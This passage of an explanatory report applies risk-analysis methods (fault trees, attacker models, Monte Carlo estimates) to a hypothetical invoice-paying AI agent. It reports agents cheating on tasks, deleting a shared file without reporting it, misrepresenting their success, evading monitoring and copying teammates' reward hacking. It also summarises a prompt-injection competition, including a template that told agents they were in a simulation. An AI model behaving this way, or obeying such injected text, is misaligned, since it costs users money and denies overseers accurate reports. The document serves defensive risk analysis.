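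### Why testing can't show very low rates

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models, when software began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that nobody could test such software long enough to show that it met its reliability targets. By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies day and night would still take 34 years.

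Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams each write a version of a program and the versions vote. The calculated failure rate is very low if the versions fail independently, but showing that they almost never fail together would require testing for about as long as before.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for some time without failing, the chance is only about 50% that it will run equally long again without failing. For the office agent, 3,000 tests without an error would give roughly even odds that the next 3,000 payments, which the provider's customers make in about 13 hours, contain no error.

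An observer who wants to be confident about a period much longer than the test needs good reasons for confidence before the test starts. Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible reasons, including experience with similar products, good development practice and mathematical proof. They judged that none could justify confidence that the most critical systems meet their required failure rates.

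The office agent has an easier target than an aircraft, and a computer can run tests far faster than a plane can accumulate flight hours, so running 3 million tests may be feasible. Knowing the right answers is harder. A person who can check 60 invoices an hour would need 25 working years to check 3 million. Software can generate invoices whose amounts it already knows, but these are tidier than real ones, such as an invoice a builder photographs on the dashboard of a van. The model may also change before the results have been useful enough to justify the testing. Two of the four models in Facchini's audit were retired within a year, and under a strict reading of the rule, the count restarts with each new version. It also restarts when the provider fixes a fault, because the fix may introduce another.

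### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the test invoices are a random sample of the real ones. Suppose again that the model misreads every invoice that lists two currencies, and that one real invoice in 500 does. If the testers used only single-currency invoices, they could run 3,000 tests without an error and report an upper bound of 2,000 wrong payments a year when the true number is 4,000. A random sample of 3,000 real invoices would contain about six with two currencies and would almost certainly expose the fault.

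Repetition causes a similar problem. A team that rewords 100 invoices 30 times each has 3,000 tests, but if failures depend on the invoice's layout, it has tried only 100 different cases. The bound is then closer to 3%, or 60,000 payments a year.

The testers also need to notice every failure, which is hard when the answer key is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents. An agent may also pass for the wrong reason. When NIST reviewed transcripts of older tests, it found agents that had solved tasks with information they would not have had in a realistic setting. If the office agent can open a folder that contains the correct amounts, a run without errors may not show that it can do the task without them.

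Touzet and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere. The office agent's provider can make its tests more like real use by running the agent on real invoices with the customers' permission, or by letting it propose payments for some months while staff continue to make them.

Testers can also choose unusual cases, as long as they adjust for how common those cases are. Pan and colleagues describe this as accelerated testing, which focuses on cases where failures are most likely or most severe, for example by feeding the system corrupted inputs or making its tools fail. If the provider tests 3,000 invoices with two currencies and finds no errors, the upper bound on this group's error rate is one in 1,000. Since the group makes up one invoice in 500, it can add at most about four wrong payments a year. A random sample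 would need 1.5 million invoices to include 3,000 with two currencies. But the method works only for groups that someone has thought of, so it gives the provider no information about invoices in a format that nobody on the team has seen.

### Breaking a failure into steps

When failures are too rare to count, reactor analysts estimate how likely each step leading to them is. In the office agent's case, a misread amount causes a wrong payment only if the checks miss it. Suppose the model misreads one amount in 1,000, for example by dropping a decimal point. The provider's software check, which compares each invoice with the firm's purchase order, misses one in 100 of these errors. A clerk then reviews the payment and misses one in ten of the errors that remain.

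An *event tree* starts with the first thing to go wrong and works forward. Each control either succeeds or fails, and every path ends in an outcome. Here the tree starts with 2,000 misread amounts a year. The software check stops 1,980 of them, the clerks stop 18, and the agent pays the other two.

A *fault tree* works backward from the failure. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes one precisely defined failure at the top, asks what would directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until each remaining cause is an event whose rate someone can estimate. The AND and OR branches work as in an attack tree.

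```
The agent pays a misread amount
  AND  The model misreads the amount       1 in 1,000
  AND  The software check misses it        1 in 100
  AND  The clerk misses it                 1 in 10
```

If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND branch:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

With 2 million payments, this gives two wrong payments a year, the same as the event tree.

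At an OR branch, the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

If the software check is also out of service 1% of the time, and payments go ahead without it, a misread gets through when the check misses it *or* is out of service. The probability is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001, or about 2%, which doubles the number of wrong payments to four a year. When the probabilities are small, analysts often ignore the overlap (0.0001 here) because it is so small.

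A fault tree is useful even before the numbers are filled in. A *minimal cut set* is a combination of events that causes the failure, but would not if any one of them were removed. With the outage included, this tree has two minimal cut sets. In one, a misread occurs and both the software check and the clerk miss it. In the other, an outage replaces the software check's mistake. If a cut set contained only one event, that event alone would cause a wrong payment. The old exchange rate in the FMEA above is such an event, because no control would catch it.

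The tree greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. The provider needs 3 million tests with no wrong payments to show directly that the agent makes at most two a year. To show that the software check misses at most one misread in 100, it needs about 300 misreads, all caught by the check. At one misread per 1,000 invoices, testers would find those in about 300,000 invoices. A few dozen planted errors would give a rough figure for the clerks' rate. Where no test is practical, analysts can use expert estimates, which the next section covers.

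### Checks that fail together

The saving depends on the events being independent, which is easy to assume without noticing. Suppose a provider without access to purchase orders replaces the software check with a second request to the same language model, which rereads the invoice and compares the amounts. The engineers plant random errors in 10,000 payments, and the model catches 99% of the errors, so they write "1 in 100" in the tree as the probability that the check misses an error.

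The figure is correct for planted errors but wrong for the model's own. A smudged decimal point that misled the model the first time may well mislead it again. If the second reading misses half of the model's misreads, the agent makes 100 wrong payments a year, not two. The tree needs the probability that each control fails *given* the failures before it:

$$P(\text{wrong payment}) = P(M) \times P(S \mid M) \times P(H \mid M, S)$$

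Here $M$ is the misread, $S$ is the automatic check missing an error and $H$ is the human missing an error. The vertical bar means "given that". The analyst can replace $P(S \mid M)$ with the miss rate from a test on unrelated errors only when the events are independent.

The clerk may not be independent either. If the screen shows a green tick beside every payment that passed the automatic check, a busy clerk could start to trust the tick. The last row of the table covers the case where clerks then miss half of the errors.

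| Assumption | Misreads a year | Past the automatic check | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 2,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Software check also out of service 1% of the time | 2,000 | 40 | 4 |
| Second reading by the same model | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Same model, and clerks who trust the tick | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

The model is equally accurate in all four rows, so better tests of the model alone would not separate them.

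Programs can fail together even when they share no code. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs were harder than others. Agents that share a model have more in common than those programs did. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components unless there is evidence that the components fail independently. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

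A model from another company would probably share fewer errors with the first, but both would still read the same smudged invoice. Comparing the invoice with the purchase order is a better check because it uses information that the invoice doesn't contain. To measure how strongly a check's errors depend on the model's, the provider can collect the model's actual misreads and run the check on them. A few dozen misreads are enough to distinguish a check that misses half of them from one that misses one in 100.

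### Measuring how reliable agents are

The tree still lacks a figure for the model's own errors. Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper by a Princeton team, measures reliability in more detail. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that had no known errors. They ran each task five times, then varied the conditions.

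| Dimension | What the researchers varied or measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of one task end the same way | Low for all the models |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, failing tools, changed data formats | Most models coped with failing tools, but many stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence has become more realistic, but often doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones |
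| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

To measure consistency, the team calculated the share of successful runs $\hat{p}$ for each task and averaged $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because the measure ignores accuracy. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The tasks with mixed results matter most to a risk analyst. If the office agent reads an awkward invoice correctly four times in five, it will probably pass a single test and then misread a fifth of similar invoices.

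The more predictable errors are, the better people can direct their attention. Suppose the agent marks 5% of invoices as doubtful and these include 90% of its misreads. Clerks could then check 100,000 invoices closely instead of skimming 2 million, and only 200 misreads would be unmarked. If the agent's doubts were unrelated to its errors, the marked invoices would contain just 5% of the misreads, and the clerks would waste their time.

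Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only a little. The improvement was moderate on the airline tasks and close to zero on the general ones. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, which may be more reliable. The study also used only one software setup per benchmark and relied on another language model to judge safety violations.

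The study can identify weaknesses, but it was not designed to measure rare failures. Even if an agent had completed all 26 airline tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 11% by the rule of three. Running each task five times does not help much, because it adds no new tasks. The results also can't provide the one-in-1,000 figure for the office agent, because that agent reads invoices and doesn't rebook flights. They are more useful as a list of things to vary in the provider's own test.

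### How far rates differ between models

Error rates can differ enormously between similar models, so a rate borrowed from one may be very inaccurate for another. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The tracker lists 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

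The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so even models from one developer can differ widely. An analyst who used the average of all 20 models in a fault tree would overstate the lowest rate more than tenfold and greatly understate the highest. A provider that switches to a cheaper model from the same company should measure the rates again.

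Small differences in the ranking mean much less. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, so the test can't show whether it cheats more or less often than a model that scored 3% or 6%. Gray Swan also chose the scenarios rather than sampling them from real work. If the office agent's model scored 4%, this would not mean that it cheats on 80,000 of 2 million payments, because most invoices offer no opportunity to cheat. A low score for one kind of failure also doesn't guarantee a low score for another. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest on the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection.

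The rate can also change when an agent works with other agents, even if the model stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The tasks were programming-style, with automatic checks that an agent could fool, so the percentages won't carry over to invoices. But a fault tree that multiplied the single agents' rates would miss this spread, because each cheat makes the next one more likely.

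### What incident databases can't tell

Public collections of agent failures are growing quickly, but they are a poor guide to how often agents fail in practice because their sizes mostly depend on what each one counts. The evaluation organisation METR lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and in all of them an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 entries, which it describes as user reports, not verified events. An automatic classifier rated 40.7% of these reports as harmless and 3.4% as severe.

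The reports in the larger collection come from places such as GitHub, where programmers file complaints about software, and the technology forum Hacker News. A programmer whose agent deletes a folder would know to report it there, but a clinic receptionist whose agent makes a mistake probably wouldn't. The AI Incident Database relies on journalism, so it rarely includes failures like a builder overpaying for bricks. No collection includes failures that nobody noticed, and these include some of the worst for an office agent, such as a wrong dose that looks plausible.

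To turn reports into a rate, an analyst would need two more numbers:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{reports}}{\text{share of failures reported} \times \text{number of uses}}$$

Suppose a database holds 100 reports of wrong payments by AI agents. If people report one failure in 1,000 and agents have made 10 million payments, the failure rate is one in 100. If people report one in ten and agents have made a billion payments, the rate is one in a million. Nobody publishes the share of failures reported or the number of payments for agents in general, so the 100 reports are compatible with both rates, which differ by a factor of 10,000. An increase in reports could likewise come from worse agents, more use or more press interest.

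Data from self-driving cars show why it helps to count uses as well as events. California required companies to report both the miles their test cars drove and each time a car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of these events from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had the most events, 224, but the lowest rate of the four companies, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had only 58 events but the highest rate, 0.593, about seven times Waymo's. A standard analysis suggested that Waymo's rate was falling slightly, but the events came in clusters, and after allowing for this the researchers could not tell whether it was. These events are not crashes, and the count leaves out cases where a car drove dangerously and nobody took over.

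A few studies of AI agents now also report failures as a share of all the cases they examined. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It started from sessions rather than complaints, so it could also count those in which nothing went wrong. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. These figures can't be used as an error rate per payment, because they describe coding sessions, each of which may contain hundreds of actions.

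The provider of the office agent can get a better estimate of its own error rate from its logs, which record every payment. It could compare 1,000 randomly chosen payments a month with the original invoices. If it found no errors in a year, the 12,000 checks would give an upper bound of one error in 4,000 payments, or 500 wrong payments a year. This sample is too small to distinguish two wrong payments a year from 100, but the provider could do so much sooner by counting the errors that clerks catch. Clerks should stop about 18 misreads a year across all customers if the automatic check works independently of the model, but about 900, or 17 a week, if it shares half of the model's errors. The provider would see the difference within a month if the approval screen recorded why clerks rejected payments.

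## Estimating how often attacks succeed

If the office agent misreads one invoice in 1,000 this year, it will probably misread about the same share next year, as long as the model and the invoices stay the same. Fraud is less predictable because fraudsters can change their methods. The simplest way to estimate the number of successful frauds is to multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each one succeeds.

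### From one email to 250 firms

Suppose each of the 250 firms that use the agent receives 200 hostile emails a year, and each email has a 0.5% chance of getting the agent to do what the attacker wants, such as changing a supplier's account number. (The next section estimates what a success costs.) A firm can then expect 200 × 0.005, or one, success a year. Some firms will have several and some none. The chance that a particular firm has at least one is

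$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{200} \approx 63\%$$

The table compares this agent with one that attackers can fool ten times as easily.

| Chance per email | Expected successes per firm | Chance of at least one at a firm | Expected successes at 250 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 63% | 250 |
| 5% | 10 | Over 99.99% | 2,500 |

The tenfold difference shows up in the totals but not in the chance of at least one success, which can't exceed 100%. An analyst who reported only that chance would make the worse agent look less than twice as bad as the other.

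The total depends only on the average chance that an email succeeds, but the 63% assumes that all the firms are equally easy to attack. Suppose that 25 firms have installed a badly designed add-on that gives each hostile email a 5% chance of success, and that no email succeeds at the other 225. The average chance is still 0.5% and the total is still 250, but the 25 firms have about ten successful attacks each and the rest have none.

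### Why past attacks are a poor guide

The provider might take the 0.5% from last year's logs. Even if they recorded every attack, they would show only what attackers chose to do that year. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses an invented example to show how misleading such records can be.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
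|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with attack B, whose overall success rate is low only because skilled attackers have rarely tried it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that attack A is the greater danger and strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences push attackers towards B, the success rate within each group will roughly double. The provider could make the same mistake if skilled fraudsters had so far sent forged notices of new bank details while beginners tried hidden instructions, because hidden instructions would then look almost harmless in the logs.

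Attackers can also investigate their options before they choose. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded and there were no defence. The defender can either cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or cut the deaths from each plan to 200,000. If the attacker must choose without investigating, B is the better choice, and the defender should protect against B alone.

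If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Protecting against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting partly against both saves 576,000. The defender's best choice is now partial protection against both, even though the estimated chance of each plan working is the same as before. A fraudster can do this kind of research by subscribing to the office agent and practising on it.

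An attacker who finds an email that works at one firm can also send it to the other 249 the same afternoon, so a year with few successful attacks is weak evidence that the next will be similar.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

US agencies faced these problems when they had to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorists. Several of their methods relied on one formula:

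$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}$$

In the formula "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence", threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Cox criticised this formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008).

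For a single target and a stated period, the formula is hard to dispute, because it multiplies conditional probabilities as a fault tree does. Problems arise when analysts estimate the three numbers separately and treat them as fixed. Cox's first objection is that the numbers are often correlated. Suppose each hostile email has a 0.9% chance of succeeding at half of the 250 firms and a 0.1% chance at the other half. The average is 0.5%, so at 200 emails per firm the estimate is still 250 successes. But if attackers learn which firms are weak and send them 380 emails each and the others 20 each, the expected total is about 430. If the weak firms also have the largest invoices, the error in the estimated loss is even larger.

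Cox also argues that the resulting risks can't properly be added together and can't show how best to divide a budget. For example, a thief who can reach the same bank account by two routes needs only one, so blocking the route with the higher score may achieve nothing. The numbers are also ambiguous. Brown and Cox point out that an attack's chance of success depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. A fraudster might wait to send the false invoice until the clerk who knows the suppliers is on holiday.

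Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the formula in 2010, calling expected loss a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They saw no fundamental difference between judging the probability of an attack and that of an earthquake, since both judgements depend on what the analyst currently knows. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples don't prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

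Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but Ezell's objection about scale is reasonable, because an analyst can seldom list everything an attacker might learn. Some of Brown and Cox's examples also require attackers to read the defender's risk analysis, which few invoice fraudsters will do. But fraudsters can see many of the agent's defences by using the agent, and that is enough to make it unsafe to assume a fixed attack rate.

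Cox instead proposes a two-level model, in which the defender works out how attackers would best respond to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the least damage after that response. Suppose a firm's office agent receives 200 hostile emails. Of these, 180 contain hidden instructions, each with a 0.5% chance of success, and 20 are forged notices of new bank details, each with a 0.4% chance. The provider can afford only one improvement. A filter would cut the chance for hidden instructions to 0.05% but leave the chance for forged notices unchanged. A rule that staff must confirm new accounts by phone would cut both chances to 0.1%.

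| Defence | Successes per firm if attackers don't adapt | Successes per firm if all use the best route left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Filter | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Phone confirmation | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The filter looks slightly better on last year's attacks but is four times worse once attackers respond. The real result will fall between the two columns, since some attackers won't notice the change and others will give up. In *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016) assign probabilities to the attackers' choices instead of assuming that attackers always find the best one. In the example, phone confirmation is the better choice if there is more than about a 5% chance that attackers switch, so the analyst can decide without predicting their behaviour precisely.

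Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) apply a similar approach to bioterrorism in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, with adversaries who observe weaknesses and adapt their plans. To use these models, someone still has to measure or guess how often each kind of attack works.

### A competition to fool AI agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a public competition on indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan ran the competition with sponsorship from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, and offered $40,000 in prizes. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

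The organisers built 41 scenarios. Agents used tools for tasks such as shopping or handling email in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8. Each scenario gave the participant one place to insert text, such as the body of an email, and one harmful action to bring about. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

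Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against even Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Against agents with tools, the setting closest to the office agent, 4.8% of attempts succeeded, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

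More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with resistance to attacks, and that correlation could easily have been chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more than general capability.

### What the competition rates mean for a defender

The 0.5% in the email example matches the best result in the competition, but the provider can't simply copy a competition rate into its risk analysis. Unlike a real fraudster, the participants could read the conversation before their text appeared in it and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the extra filters that some normally apply. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attempt, not as estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

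That description fits an average attempt, but a defender could still face worse, partly because the competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent also hid the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so its official rate was roughly half as high. If the office agent sends money to a thief, the money is gone even if the agent mentions it afterwards.

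More seriously, the average includes beginners' attempts and failed experiments, while a real attacker can choose which email to send. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same models, at least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again. So an email that has worked once on one of these models may be about 100 times as likely to work as a typical attempt.

For the office agent, this greatly raises the estimate. At a 0.5% success rate, a fraudster who practises on their own copy needs about 200 tries on average to find an email that works. If that email then works half the time, sending it once to each of the 250 firms would bring about 125 successes. At the average rate, 250 emails would bring only one or two. The true number would probably be lower than 125, because the researchers repeated the attacks in identical conversations and real mailboxes differ.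 But the firms' agents share a model, tools and standing instructions, so the fraudster's practice copy resembles all of them.

Some attacks work across models and tasks. The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. A provider may therefore gain little by switching models after an attack. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A single participant submitted all 63 versions of this template. For an analyst, the number of hostile emails therefore matters less than whether one capable person is interested in attacking the product.

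The competition is more useful for comparing models, because they were all tested on the same scenarios by similar numbers of attackers, but the comparison goes out of date quickly. Of the replayed attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The office agent's provider should run similar tests on its own product with its filters switched on, and record how many attempts the testers needed and how well their best attack worked in other customers' settings.

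### A six-step method for estimating attacks

Testing an agent cannot show how many people will attack it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate such numbers when data are scarce. The method was developed mainly for cyberattacks carried out with AI, not for attacks on AI systems.

The analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The team's lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, far too many to model. The team keeps those that have been common or are plausible, and those in which AI is likely to make a difference.

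In the second step, the analyst builds each scenario from four factors:

$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{loss per success}$$

To estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, the analyst divides it into a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code there. The analyst estimates the probability of each step, assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. Dividing the chain into more steps makes each question easier to answer, but it also forces the analyst to specify one route and ignore others. For example, an expert may know roughly how often a group breaks into banks but not how often it does so by each method.

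The third step sets a baseline, an estimate of the risk without useful help from AI, based on past incidents and expert review. To test the review, the team gave an expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

The analyst then picks indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI system can do. The team uses benchmarks because they are cheap to run on each new model. A good benchmark for this purpose has tasks that resemble the attack and that current models can't completely solve.

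In the fifth step, experts estimate how the factors would change with better AI. For example, they might consider a hacking task and estimate how likely a criminal group would be to write working malware with a model that can reliably solve that task but none harder. For each estimate, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the range helps reduce overconfidence. Under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), the experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group and answer again, and the analyst combines the second answers.

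The last step is *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how uncertain the total is and which factors contribute most to the uncertainty.

Simulation also avoids a common mistake, which is to multiply the best guesses. Suppose an expert thinks that a firm receives between 50 and 1,000 hostile emails a year, most likely 200, and that each has a chance of between 0.1% and 5%, most likely 0.5%. The best guesses multiply to one success a year. For quantities without a natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

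$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{best guess} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

If the analyst applies this method to both factors and treats the limits as absolute, the means are about 308 emails and 1.2%. If the two factors are independent, the expected number of successes is about 3.6 a year. It is this high because both ranges extend much further upwards than downwards. The possible results run from 0.05 to 50 a year, and reporting only the mean would hide this range.

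The simulation's accuracy still depends on its structure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. Cox's objection about correlation therefore still applies, even with thousands of random draws. Murray and colleagues also warn that the method probably underestimates risk when rare, extreme losses make up much of the total.

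### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. The scenarios range from an amateur sending phishing emails to one state spying on another, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of infrastructure. The indicators are the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities.

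Only nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists the team approached agreed to take part. The panel covered one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because that scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The experts agreed more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

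For the other scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On the scenario that both the model and the human panel estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimates implied a far greater increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The model also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes little sense if the system can still solve the easier ones.

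In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The relative increase was largest for the amateur's phishing emails. The estimates were higher still for an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. The cause of the increase varied by scenario, since AI sometimes led to more attacks and sometimes to better ones.

The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. That may be true, but part of the fall seems to come from the model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Such ranges can lower the mean, and with it the estimated risk, even when nobody believes that attacks have become less likely. In the email example, narrowing the range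 from 50–1,000 to 150–250 cuts the mean from 308 to 200, even though the best guess stays at 200.

The direction of most results is plausible, but their sizes deserve little trust, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Only one scenario had a human panel, and the models leave out most of what defenders might do in response. AI systems have also advanced since the estimates were made. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a discussion of the work on the LessWrong forum, the team agrees that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation and plans to add other kinds of evidence.

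A commenter there suggests that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) asked experts about the damage from worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. Their median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled if AI that could build such worms became widely available. The sample was small. Asking directly takes far less work than building a model with ten factors, but the answer doesn't show a defender which step of the attack to block.

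### Using the method for attacks on an AI system

Most of the six steps carry over to attacks on the office agent, where AI is the target.

| Step | What changes for attacks on the agent |
|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Little; the list of attackers and the attack tree supply them |
| Build them | The chain now includes the agent, its tools and the clerk |
| Set a baseline | The comparison is with a firm whose staff handle invoices without the agent |
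| Pick indicators | Tests of how well the agent resists attack replace tests of hacking skill |
| Ask experts | The panel needs people who know invoice fraud as well as AI security |
| Simulate | Nothing, including the problem of factors that rise together |

The baseline is easy to forget, because it means studying a system without any AI. Fraudsters sent false invoices long before firms had agents, and clerks paid some of them. If a firm lost money to one such fraud per year before it installed an agent and still loses money to one per year, the agent has not increased the number of successful frauds, although the firm may need different defences.

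The indicators need the most new work. A hacking benchmark measures how much a model could help an attacker, but not how easily the model itself can be fooled. The provider's own injection tests are closer to what the panel needs. The panel's experts should estimate separately how often a first attempt succeeds and how often an email succeeds once someone has perfected it on another copy, since the competition suggests that the two rates could differ a hundredfold. They should also estimate how attackers would respond to each planned defence, so that the provider can run the simulation once with last year's mix of attacks and once with attackers who adapt.

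## Estimating the damage from one failure

To estimate risk from an error rate, an analyst also needs to know how much harm each error does. Two hundred wrong payments a year might be fixed with 200 phone calls to honest suppliers, or they might bankrupt several small firms. The harm depends on both the payments and the firms.

### Effect, exposure and vulnerability

Researchers who study natural disasters divide risk into *hazard*, *exposure* and *vulnerability*. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, exposure is the people and property it could reach, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them, which depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, apply this division to AI. They point out that there is no risk if any of the three is missing, and that even a minimal hazard can lead to disaster if exposure is high.

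Once a failure has happened, its direct effect takes the place of the hazard:

$$\text{damage} = \text{effect} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{vulnerability}$$

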